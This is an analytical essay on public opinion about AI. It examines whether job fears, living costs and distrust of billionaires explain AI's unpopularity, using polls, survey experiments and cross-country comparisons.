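| Message | Preferred top income tax rate | Preferred tax rate on large companies | Feelings toward the billionaire and his company |
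|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | No clear change | No clear change | More negative |
| Spending | +2.0 points | +1.8 points | No clear change |
| Fortune | +1.9 points | +1.5 points | No clear change |
| Taxes | −3.9 points | −3.9 points | No clear change |

Before seeing these results, 81 academic experts predicted that every message would raise the preferred income tax rate, by 5 to 10 points on average. When the researchers surveyed people again about a month later, the effects were typically half as large, and the effect of the message about fortunes had disappeared.

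The message about taxes backfired even though it convinced people that billionaires pay unfairly little. Perez-Truglia and Yusof think people are reluctant to move far from the current rate. Suppose a woman believes billionaires pay 30% and wants them to pay 40%. If she learns that they pay only 20%, a 40% rate would double their taxes, so she may settle for 35%.

The message about luck made people think less of the billionaire and his company, but it didn't make them want to tax either one more. The picture of the mansion made people want higher taxes without making them like the billionaire any less. A person's opinion of Musk or Zuckerberg is therefore a poor guide to what that person wants the government to do about their companies.

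The effect on Microsoft's image offers some support for the claim about owners. If a story about Gates can lower opinions of Microsoft, one about Altman could presumably lower opinions of OpenAI. But the effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation on a scale that combined feelings about Gates and Microsoft, and people can think less of a company without thinking less of its technology.

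The experiment doesn't show whether the image of the rich changes views of AI, because its main results cover taxes and feelings about billionaires and their companies. The later survey opened with questions about people's use of generative AI (programs that produce text or images) and their attitudes to it. The researchers added these questions only to hide the connection with the first survey, and the paper's main text doesn't report the answers. Those answers could show whether a message about a billionaire still affected views of AI a month later, though any effect would probably be very small by then. The sample leaned young and educated, and only 18% were Republicans.

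### A better test

A direct test would be to describe the same AI product to everyone and vary only its owner. The product could be software that helps a local clinic find cancer in scans. Researchers could tell one group that a billionaire owns the company that makes the software, tell another that a nonprofit owns the company, and tell a third nothing about the owner. They would then ask whether the clinic should use the software and whether AI is good or bad for society.

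At least some respondents should read about an unnamed billionaire. Naming Musk could make Democrats more hostile and Republicans less so, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. People might also assume that a nonprofit would take better care of their medical data, so every group should read the same description of the software's safety and privacy. Researchers could also vary who receives the profits, to separate dislike of the owner from beliefs about who gains.

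Such an experiment is feasible. It would need about 1,600 people in each of three groups, or about 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. That is roughly half as many as Perez-Truglia and Yusof surveyed.

### Using products from people you dislike

One objection to the claim that distrust of billionaires turns people against AI is that people happily use products from companies whose owners they dislike. Most Americans have an unfavorable opinion of Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, yet Facebook and Amazon remain very popular.

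The objection gives some reason to doubt that resentment of owners affects what people buy. But people can use a product and still disapprove of it. Someone may shop at Amazon because it is cheap and also want the government to break it up. Sun's AI populists can likewise use ChatGPT and object to the people behind it.

People who dislike a company's owner may stop buying its products if they have a good alternative. In 2025 protesters picketed Tesla showrooms over Musk's work for the Trump administration, and some Tesla owners sold their cars. They mostly didn't turn against electric cars, since they could buy one from another company. Chatbots are even easier to replace. Someone who dislikes Musk can switch from Grok to Claude, so disliking one owner is a reason to choose a different AI rather than to oppose all AI. People would turn against AI as a whole only if they thought its owners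 were all much the same, as many of the young adults in the CNBC poll seem to.

Some people use AI only because they can't avoid it. One young man told Change Research that AI was "forced upon me" whenever he searched on Google, and others complained that they couldn't opt out. They resent a company's power over them, which is close to what AI populists object to. But their complaints don't depend on how rich Google's founders are, and they would probably be just as annoyed if a nonprofit ran the search engine.

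## Do these grievances reinforce one another, or share a common cause?

Fear of losing work, high bills and distrust of the very rich each seem to explain only part of AI's unpopularity, but they may matter more in combination. Someone who struggles to pay the rent has more to fear from losing a job than someone with savings, so the two worries together could lower a person's opinion of AI by more than the sum of their separate effects. One grievance could also produce another, for example if news of layoffs makes people anxious about their bills. Or the grievances may share a common cause, such as a person's party or gloomy outlook, and may then have little effect on each other or on opinion of AI.

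### Do voters see one threat?

The boldest claim that these grievances belong together comes from the March 2026 report by Blue Rose Research, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. It argues that voters don't experience the cost of living and AI as separate issues. They see "one unified threat", in which an elite that has already rigged the system uses new technology to rig it further. The report's main figures come from two online surveys:

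| Survey | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| December 8–9, 2025; 6,265 people | Life has become less affordable over the past year | 61% |
| December 8–9, 2025; 6,265 people | America is "rigged for the elite" | 64% |
| March 11, 2026; 6,594 people | Concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% |
| March 11, 2026; 6,594 people | Concerned that they or a relative will lose a job to AI in the next year | 56% |
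| March 11, 2026; 6,594 people | Concerned that they or a relative will lose a job in the next year | 52% |

The questions about living costs come from a survey taken three months before the one on AI and jobs. The report breaks down many answers by how people vote, but it has no table that breaks down views of AI by views of living costs, so we can't tell whether people who feel under financial pressure worry about AI more than other people do.

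Many people must hold both views because both are so common. If 61% find life less affordable and 79% worry that the government has no plan, at least 40% must hold both views. If the views were unrelated, the overlap would be about 48%, so only an overlap clearly above that would be evidence of a link.

More people were concerned about losing a job in their family to AI than about losing one for any reason, even though the second concern includes the first. Mentioning AI probably makes job loss easier to picture, or leads some people to express their general feeling about AI. The two figures are also close, which suggests that many of those who fear losing a job to AI also feel insecure about work for other reasons.

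Other Blue Rose results suggest that people can tell these grievances apart. When the firm asked how the government should pay for a program to protect workers from AI job losses, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% chose a tax on people with more than $50 million. Support for the company tax was almost the same among Kamala Harris's voters (47%) and Donald Trump's (50%), even though 88% of Harris voters and only 41% of Trump voters had called America rigged. Apparently, people can think the system is basically fair and still want AI companies to pay for the program. The question's wording favored the company tax, though, because charging AI companies for AI job losses is natural.

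AI's low rank among voters' concerns also suggests that most don't see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. In the December survey, 65% said the changes they most wanted concerned basic economic needs such as health care and groceries, but in January AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. It was rising faster than any other issue, though, so voters may have been starting to connect the two.

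### Testing campaign videos

Blue Rose also ran survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026 to estimate how much individual videos increased support for Democrats. It tested more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts and influencers. Videos with a populist message about AI increased support more than videos on other topics.

The report's example of such a script opens by claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and warns that "mega-corporations" will fire everyone and keep the profits. It then offers an "American Stability Plan", which would give anyone who loses a job to AI a new one and protect their income up to $250,000 a year. The plan would also guarantee health care and protect people from losing their homes. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it.

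These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the survey percentages, but they measure support for a party. A viewer could vote for the plan because it promises free health care, without changing their opinion of AI. The script also combines fear of losing work, the cost of housing and resentment of billionaires, so its success wouldn't show which of them persuaded people, or whether they were more persuasive together than apart. Blue Rose could find out more by testing the promises and the warning about AI separately.

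### Objections to the Blue Rose report

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, dismissed the report as a campaign tool. Its response, *Polling as Propaganda*, accuses Blue Rose of asking leading questions for a partisan purpose.

Blue Rose and ITIF both have something to gain. *Democrats Need to Face Why Trump Won*, a 2025 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, introduced Blue Rose as a Democratic polling firm and David Shor as its head of data science. Shor is the pollster whose ranking of issues Andrew Hall cited. In the same month as its report on affordability, the firm produced *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) for the climate coalition America Is All In, and used the 64% figure there too. A firm that advises campaigns benefits if its clients believe it has found a winning subject. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet,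 Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the donors that gave more than $10,000 in a year. These companies would pay the taxes that Blue Rose's respondents favored.

ITIF is right about some of the questions. One asked whether the government should put helping workers first, even if that limits technology companies' profits, or put innovation first, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. They had no way to say that AI might benefit both workers and companies, so the result greatly exaggerates how many people see a conflict between the two. The question about a rigged America has a similar fault, because it has no good answer for someone who thinks the rich have unfair advantages but people can still get ahead through hard work. When the same survey let people tick any statements that applied to them, only 43%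 ticked one saying that the very wealthy seem to play by different rules. People tend to skip items in a long list, so the true share is probably between that 43% and the 64% from the question about a rigged America.

The objection that Blue Rose primed people with emotional language is much weaker. ITIF objects to a phrase about using new technology to "further stack the deck", but that phrase comes from the summary of Blue Rose's report, and there is no sign that respondents saw it. Blue Rose also asked about a rigged America in December and about AI in January and March, so the first question is unlikely to have influenced the answers to the others.

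ITIF also argues that the report confuses anxiety about living costs with concern about technology, when the underlying grievance is inflation and stagnant wages. This is a strong objection because Blue Rose treated two common complaints as one without a table linking them. But ITIF has no evidence that they are separate either. It adds that median wages have grown modestly, which does little to show that people are wrong about affordability, because prices can rise as much as wages or more.

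Both organizations chose convenient figures. ITIF complains that the report buries its most balanced finding, that 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about AI's future development. But ITIF doesn't mention that, on the same slide, pessimists about AI's effect on society outnumbered optimists by more than two to one.

The partisan purpose affects some results more than others. Blue Rose has good reason to measure opinion accurately for its clients, but little reason to publish dull findings. Pollsters with no ties to Democrats have found similar levels of worry about jobs, and ITIF itself accepts that the anxieties are real. But as ITIF says, the script's claim about 75% of jobs has no credible basis. It goes far beyond even Dario Amodei's warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, so the experiments partly show how well a frightening exaggeration works.

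### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

A better way to look for a link is to ask the same people about several of AI's economic effects. The political scientists Sophie Borwein and Beatrice Magistro did this with three colleagues in a 2026 study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, describes a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. According to Magistro's *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026), YouGov carried out the survey in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. The questions covered AI's effects on hiring, wages, prices and product quality, and whether AI would complement workers (make their skills more useful) or replace them.

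The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups that nobody has defined in advance. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few hidden groups, and that each group has its own probability of giving each answer. Within a group, a person's answer to one question tells us nothing about their answer to another. The chance that a randomly chosen person gives a particular set of answers is therefore

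*P*(answers) = Σ (share of people in the group × product of that group's probabilities for each answer),

where the sum runs over all the groups. A computer looks for the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the real answers.

Suppose half of the public are pessimists, of whom 80% expect AI to cut jobs and 80% expect it to raise prices. The other half are optimists, with 20% expecting each. Half of all people then expect job cuts and half expect higher prices, so 25% would hold both beliefs if the two were unrelated across the public. But if the beliefs are unrelated only within each group, 64% of the pessimists and 4% of the optimists hold both, or 34% of the public. Latent class analysis uses many such excess overlaps to infer the groups that could have produced them.

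Borwein and colleagues found four groups:

- **Complementers** think AI will improve workers' skills, create jobs, raise wages and lower prices.
- **Substituters** think AI will replace workers and make economic conditions worse.
- **Skeptics** doubt that AI will have the effects people promise. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which summarizes Magistro's next project, describes them as lacking decisive views.
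- **Uncertains** don't know what to expect.

The main disagreement over policy is between the Complementers and the Substituters. Complementers favor policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay someone loses by having to take a lower-paid job. Substituters favor policies that delay job losses, such as taxes on automation and stricter regulation of AI. They also favor limits on immigration, even though these would not stop a company from replacing its staff with software. This suggests that they want protection from economic competition generally, and that AI may be just one source of it.

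The two groups still agree on more than these labels suggest. According to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, people of every party ranked retraining first when researchers described various economic shocks and asked how the government should respond.

The survey offers some of the best evidence that fears about work and fears about prices go together, since people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect it to harm consumers. But latent class analysis assumes that hidden groups of respondents are the only reason the answers go together, so it can't test whether one fear causes the other. People may also infer AI's effects from a general feeling about it. Someone who dislikes AI may say that it will cut jobs, raise prices and make products worse without having thought much about any of these effects. These beliefs also don't show whether people who already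 struggle with their bills are the ones who expect AI to do harm.

The link between these beliefs and party seems to have changed since the survey. Magistro told Northeastern that Complementers tended to be liberal and Substituters conservative, but Democrats have since become more worried about AI than Republicans. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, cautions that the study covers only one point in time. Magistro plans four more survey waves of 2,000 people each over 18 months to track how these beliefs change.

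People's position in society may also influence what they think AI will do. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought technology complements workers, while the constituents were more likely to think it replaces them. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences between the groups. Politicians were more skeptical in places with high exposure to earlier automation, so past experience may be one source of pessimism.

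### Shared gains and optimism

In a more recent Economist/YouGov poll, conducted on May 9–11, 2026, 69% of those who thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains for everyone were pessimistic about its long-term impact on society (YouGov, 2026). Among those who thought shared gains were likely, 55% were optimistic. YouGov's other figures imply that about 19% of them were pessimistic, a gap in pessimism of about 50 points between the two groups.

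Party loyalty alone can't explain a gap that large, because Democrats and Republicans differed by only 13 points in their pessimism. But the two questions are very similar, since someone who believes AI will benefit everyone economically already believes that a large part of its effect on society will be good. The link is good evidence that beliefs about who will benefit economically from AI are part of people's overall judgment of it, but weaker evidence that they cause that judgment.

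Fear for jobs was also strongly linked to pessimism about AI. Among people who were very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, 74% were pessimistic about AI's impact on society, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried at all. If this fear caused the whole difference and everyone stopped worrying, overall pessimism would fall from 51% to about 35%, still above the 25% who were optimistic. Fear for the family's jobs could therefore account for at most about a third of the pessimism.

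Worry about jobs and doubt about shared gains don't always go together. Adults under 30 were the most likely to worry about their family's jobs, but they were also more likely than older people to expect gains for everyone. Democrats were the most doubtful about shared gains. People with family incomes under $50,000 were more likely to worry about jobs than people with higher incomes (56% to 47%). Semafor found a similar income divide in the Ipsos survey of workers for Groundwork Collaborative, where four in ten of those earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. If all these views came from a single grievance, the same groups should be the most likely to hold each of them.

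### How party can create a link

Party loyalty alone could link hardship with dislike of AI, because Democrats are currently more likely than Republicans both to feel worse off and to dislike AI.

For example, a hypothetical sample contains 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans. Among the Democrats, 83% feel worse off and 63% call AI bad for society. Among the Republicans, 40% feel worse off and 47% call AI bad. The example assumes that within each party, people who feel worse off are no more likely than others to call AI bad.

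| Group | People who feel worse off | Of these, call AI bad | Everyone else | Of these, call AI bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 830 | 523 (63%) | 170 | 107 (63%) |
| Republicans | 400 | 188 (47%) | 600 | 282 (47%) |
| Both parties | 1,230 | 711 (58%) | 770 | 389 (51%) |

Hardship has no effect on views of AI in this example. People who feel worse off are still 7 points more likely to call AI bad, because Democrats, who view AI more negatively, make up two-thirds of that group and less than a quarter of everyone else. If a pollster ignored party, the gap could easily be reported as hardship turning people against AI.

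The percentages in the example come from two real polls. The shares who feel worse off are those of Harris and Trump voters who told Blue Rose Research that life had become less affordable. The shares who call AI bad are those of Democrats and Republicans in ABC News's October poll. The example doesn't measure how strongly hardship and dislike of AI are linked, but it shows that a gap of about 7 points would be no evidence for the economic explanation, because party alone could produce it. Even if every Democrat felt worse off and no Republican did, party alone would produce a gap of only 16 points, the difference between the parties over AI. A larger gap would need another explanation as well.

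Party probably affects whether people feel worse off as well as what they think of AI. Harris voters were twice as likely as Trump voters to say life had become less affordable, although both face much the same prices. People tend to judge the economy more harshly when the other party holds the presidency. Partisanship probably also affects answers to ABC's question about AI and inequality, on which the parties were 30 points apart.

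The usual remedy is to compare people within each party, which makes the gap in the example disappear. But if hardship influences which party people support, this can also remove part of hardship's real effect. Suppose a man loses his savings, becomes a Democrat because of it and then adopts his new party's dislike of AI. Hardship turned him against AI, but a comparison among Democrats would not show this.

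Other differences between people could hide a real link between hardship and views of AI. Black Americans have lower incomes on average than white Americans and, in Blue Rose's polling, were more optimistic about AI. Combining the two groups could therefore make the link look weaker than it is within each group. Researchers have to adjust for party, age, race, education and use of AI together, and may still miss something.

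### A general outlook as the common cause

Explanations of these grievances may leave out how people feel about science and technology in general. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples to test which attitudes best predicted whether someone thought AI was good or bad for humanity. The strongest predictor was optimism about science and technology in general, which was also among the leading predictors in every country sample.

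This fits *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which found that Americans' concern about AI was associated with their trust in science, their experience with chatbots, and whether they preferred caution or unrestricted innovation.

But a common cause has to influence both attitudes. Dislike of technology might well make someone hostile to AI, but there is no obvious reason it would make groceries feel expensive. How optimistic people are about science therefore better explains why those who dislike AI also dislike other technologies than why they might resent billionaires. A general belief that the country is getting worse could more plausibly produce all these views, including the expectation that AI will destroy jobs.

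However, broad outlooks don't divide people neatly into supporters and opponents of AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, not their views of AI. The share with a favorable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the variation was within groups. Support for redistribution helped to distinguish AI's supporters from its opponents in only some groups.

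Distrust of institutions could also be a common cause. In a global survey, the public relations firm Edelman counted people as aggrieved if they believed that business and government serve narrow interests and benefit the wealthy. Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025) reports that people with a high sense of grievance rated business 81 points lower on ethics than people with a low sense of grievance did. The high-grievance group also said that business was doing too little about affordability, job retraining, climate change, misinformation and discrimination. Someone with all these complaints probably distrusts business in general, and would distrust AI companies too, whatever those companies did.

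*Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) applied latent class analysis to Latin American surveys from 2017 to 2023 and found a similar pattern. Its "Disillusioned Pessimists" had little trust in government or the courts and consistently reported the most fear that AI would take jobs, though by small margins. They were more optimistic about their own economic future than about their country's, so their fear may have reflected their view of the country more than personal hardship.

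### What an interaction would look like

Even if two grievances share a cause, they could also reinforce each other. To find out, researchers have to divide people into four groups according to whether they have each grievance. Suppose a survey finds these shares calling AI bad for society:

| | Not afraid of losing job | Afraid of losing job |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the bills | 40% | 55% |
| Struggles to pay the bills | 50% | 75% |

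Trouble with bills alone adds 10 points, and fear for one's job alone adds 15. If the two effects added up, 65% of the people with both problems would call AI bad. The actual figure is 75%, so there is an interaction of 10 points. A figure of 58% would be a negative interaction. It might mean that either grievance is enough to turn most people against AI, so that a second one makes little difference.

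Researchers usually write this as an equation:

*share calling AI bad = a + b × bills + c × job fear + d × (bills × job fear)*

Here "bills" equals 1 for people who struggle to pay and 0 for everyone else, and "job fear" works the same way. In the example, *a* is 40, *b* is 10, *c* is 15 and *d* is 10. The grievances reinforce each other if *d* is above zero. A survey can show that living costs and fear for jobs both predict dislike of AI, which makes *b* and *c* positive, without showing whether *d* is positive too.

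Such a test needs many respondents. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two equal groups, a poll needs about 800 people. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point interaction, it needs about 3,100, because each of the four percentages has its own sampling error. The October poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,545 adults, so it could reliably detect only interactions of about 11 points or more, and only if the four groups were equal in size. The March survey by Blue Rose Research could have detected an interaction of about 7 points if the firm had also asked respondents about their living costs.

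An interaction between grievances can be hard to detect when opinion of AI is already very negative. If 90% of people who fear for their jobs call AI bad, trouble paying bills can raise that share by at most 10 points. A scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" would help, because people who already think AI is bad could still move toward "extremely bad".

Jacobs reports a related interaction between perceived threat from AI and what people value in work. For each standard deviation of perceived threat, the guaranteed income that workers wanted before leaving their job fell by two to four percentage points of their salary. The drop was steeper among people who valued the work itself or the community than among those who worked mainly for pay. Belief in a rigged system followed a similar pattern, but the people who worked for pay were already the most negative about AI's political effects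 and may have had less room to become more so. None of these results show whether financial hardship makes fear of AI worse.

An experiment could avoid the problem of party loyalty. Researchers would show one group a text about AI and job losses, a second group a text about AI and electricity bills, a third group both texts, and a fourth group a neutral text. The messages would reinforce each other if reading both increased hostility by more than the two separate effects added together. Reading two texts takes longer than reading one, so the researchers should add neutral material to the single texts to make them as long as the pair.

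A conjoint experiment can do this on a larger scale. It shows people imaginary scenarios and varies several features at random, so that a scenario with job losses is equally likely to come with rising or falling prices. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used this method with 6,000 Americans and Canadians in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. The method can show whether people object more to job losses when prices are also rising. To learn whether people who already struggle with prices object more than others, researchers would also have to ask participants about their finances before showing them the scenarios.

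## Is the pattern the same in other countries?

Americans' views of AI and of the economy both depend partly on party loyalty, which makes it hard to tell whether one influences the other. Other countries have different parties, and prices rose in nearly all of them after 2020, so comparing them can help. If living costs turn people against AI, then AI should be least popular where prices rose most or where people are gloomiest about the economy. International surveys instead show more worry about AI in rich countries than in poorer ones, with some large exceptions.

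### Where people worry most

Two surveys published in September 2026 each covered 37 countries. In Gallup's survey, more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew's survey found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These findings can both be right, because people can feel good about AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs, as many heavy users in the United States do.

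In these surveys, people in rich countries worry more about AI. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses. Americans were the third most pessimistic, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). So the United States is not the only country where people use AI a lot and expect it to do harm.

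The United States may be the country most hostile to AI. GZERO Media (2026) described a 15-country poll by the research firm Public First, in which the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society. France, Britain and Germany were the next most negative, while Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive.

### Prices, growth and inequality

An earlier Pew survey is better for comparing countries because it used random samples and published full results. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025, plus 5,023 Americans that June. The table shows the results for ten countries alongside rounded official figures for prices and growth, and World Bank estimates of inequality. Inequality is measured by the Gini index, which would be 0 if everyone had the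 same income and 100 if one person had all of it.

| Country | More concerned than excited about AI | More excited than concerned | Rise in consumer prices, 2020–2024 | Economic growth, 2024 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 21% | 3% | 42 |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 18% | 1% | 34 |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 29% | 3% | 52 |
| Britain | 39% | 13% | 23% | 1% | 32 |
| Argentina | 39% | 13% | About 1,800% | −1% | 41 |
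| Germany | 29% | 17% | 19% | 0% | 32 |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 9% | 0% | 32 |
| Turkey | 26% | 19% | About 400% | 3% | 44 |
| India | 19% | 16% | 24% | 7% | 26 |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 14% | 2% | 33 |

Turkey fits least well with the idea that rising prices make people hostile to AI. Prices there rose about fivefold in four years, yet Turks were only about half as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned about AI. Italians were as concerned as Americans, although prices rose slightly less in Italy than in the US.

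Across these ten countries, the rank correlation between concern and price rises is about 0.1, and between concern and growth about −0.1. A rank correlation is +1 if the countries are in the same order in both lists, −1 if the order is reversed and around 0 if the lists are unrelated. With so few countries, anything between about −0.65 and +0.65 could easily be due to chance.

Inequality correlates more strongly, at about 0.45, but that figure depends heavily on India. India's Gini index is low partly because it is based on household spending, which varies less than income. Surveys of Indian incomes find much more inequality. If India ranked second to Brazil in inequality, the correlation would fall to about 0.1.

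Price rises alone don't measure affordability, because incomes can rise too. Turkey, for example, raised its minimum wage several times in these years. How people feel about the economy might be a better measure, but South Korea doesn't fit the pattern well on that measure either. Pew interviewed South Koreans in the months after parliament impeached their president, when consumer confidence had fallen sharply, and they were less concerned about AI than people in any of the other 24 countries surveyed.

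The timing doesn't support the explanation either. Inflation was high almost everywhere between 2022 and 2025, yet Ipsos surveys in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) show that people in many countries became more likely over those years to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### Why are many emerging economies more optimistic?

Part of the difference probably comes from who answers the surveys. Ipsos interviews people online, which leaves out much of the poor and rural population in countries where many people are offline or rarely online. The people it misses are likely to be less positive about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the 25 countries surveyed. In many countries, people who used the internet less were also more likely to be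 mainly concerned.

Indonesia shows how much the sample could matter. It is among the countries most excited about AI in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. But in Pew's in-person interviews, 32% of Indonesians were mainly concerned and only 14% mainly excited, close to the figures for the typical country. Brazilians were among the most positive in the Public First poll but among the most concerned in Pew's. The polls also asked different questions, so the samples may not fully explain these differences.

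Some people in poorer countries also have no opinion yet. About a quarter of Indians didn't answer Pew's question about concern and excitement, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Concern is therefore low in India partly because many people are unfamiliar with AI. But unfamiliarity can't explain the low concern in Japan, where 53% had heard a lot about AI and only 28% were mainly concerned.

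Another likely reason is that people in these countries expect to gain from AI. According to Ipsos, the countries where people are most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. People who have seen new technology arrive as incomes rose may reasonably expect the same from AI. A country with fewer office jobs also has fewer people whose work a chatbot can do. This fits Frey's theory that attitudes to technology follow incomes. But people who are excited about AI may simply expect it to be good for everything, including the economy.

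National wealth doesn't fully explain the differences between countries, however. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) puts Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI. In Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, more than 80% of people expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

Trust in government is a third possible explanation. In Pew's 2025 data, 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Poushter and colleagues found that people more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Someone who expects the government to deal with layoffs or fraud has less to fear from AI. But liking AI could also make people worry less about how well their government controls it.

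### Democracy and acceptance of AI

A Hungarian working paper, *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), suggests that political systems explain part of the difference. It uses an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted by KPMG and the University of Melbourne between November 2024 and January 2025. In that survey, people in emerging economies used AI more and viewed it more favorably. The paper compares each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10.

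People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI. The table shows how much each measure changed, on the survey's own scales, for each extra point in a country's democracy score. The population controls are sex, age, education and GDP per person. The AI literacy controls are knowledge of AI, training in it and confidence in using it.

| Measure | No controls | Population controls | AI literacy controls | Both |
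|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 | −0.046 |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.093 | −0.051 | −0.044 |

With both sets of controls, the link with acceptance shrinks by about two-thirds, and the link with trust is no longer statistically significant. A five-point rise in a country's democracy score, roughly the distance from a semi-authoritarian regime to a full democracy, then goes with a small fall in acceptance of about 0.2 points.

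Controlling for democracy also reduced the gap between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%. Adding the other controls made the gap small or statistically insignificant. Much of the greater optimism in poorer countries may therefore reflect their political systems, their younger populations and how familiar the people surveyed were with AI.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to unexplained decisions from their government may mind them less from software. They also mention deference to authority and a tendency to defend whatever system one lives under. A simpler explanation is that some people in authoritarian countries hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

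The result held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and with other democracy indexes. It also held with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so AI's effects on democracy can't be the only reason for it. But the fullest model uses 11 variables to explain differences among 47 countries, or about four countries per variable. The researchers warn that they can't add many more controls and that their results are correlations.

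### Britain and the Nordic countries

Britain seems at first to support the economic explanation. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, and a typical household's energy bill roughly doubled within a year. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons said products and services that use AI made them nervous, compared with a 32-country average of 50%. Only 29% of Britons said they were excited about these products and services.

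The energy shock was much worse in Britain than in the United States, but Britons were less concerned about AI in Pew's survey (39%, compared with 50% of Americans). Concern was only four points higher in Britain than in France, although prices rose by 23% in Britain between 2020 and 2024 and by about 14% in France. One reason may be that Britons had little cause to blame AI for their energy bills, which rose mainly because gas became expensive around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

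In Britain, 47% of women were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 32% of men. This 15-point gap is larger than the four-point gap between countries. As in the United States, women were more worried than men, even though both paid the same prices.

If Americans fear AI because losing a job could ruin them, people in Nordic countries with generous unemployment benefits should have less to fear. Denmark is the usual example. Employers there can dismiss staff fairly easily, but members of an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90% of their previous pay, subject to a monthly ceiling, for as long as two years.

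Finland fits this prediction. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzed a survey of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries that asked whether people worried about AI and other machines taking over many human jobs within ten years. About 43% of Finns were worried, compared with 68% of Americans and an average of 60%. Finns were less worried even though more than 8% of their workforce was unemployed in 2024, about twice the American rate.

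Lithuania makes this harder to interpret. Lithuanians were also among the least worried, but their benefits are less generous than Finland's, and prices there rose by about 19% in 2022 alone. The survey question was also about whether machines would take jobs, while good benefits should mainly affect whether people think losing a job would be a disaster. Benefits also replace only income, and Jacobs' survey, which included Danes, suggests that many people want more from work than pay.

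Another problem is that the interviews took place at different times in different countries, between late 2022 and early 2026. Some people answered when ChatGPT was new, and others after three years of news about AI and layoffs.

### Who wants AI regulated?

People with higher incomes are more supportive of regulating AI, which is not what one would expect if regulation appealed mainly to people who feel left behind. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support also rose with age, education and knowledge of AI, but neither occupation nor left–right ideology made a significant difference.

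People who saw AI as a high risk to society were also more supportive of regulation, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. In the 2023 American survey, people who trusted AI companies were less likely to want AI slowed down. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because regulating AI is different from slowing it down, and a person can trust a company and still think it needs rules. The lack of a significant link between trust and support for regulation is a problem for the claim about owners, since people who distrust the companies should be especially keen to control them.

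The study also included a conjoint experiment. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The researchers varied three features at random:

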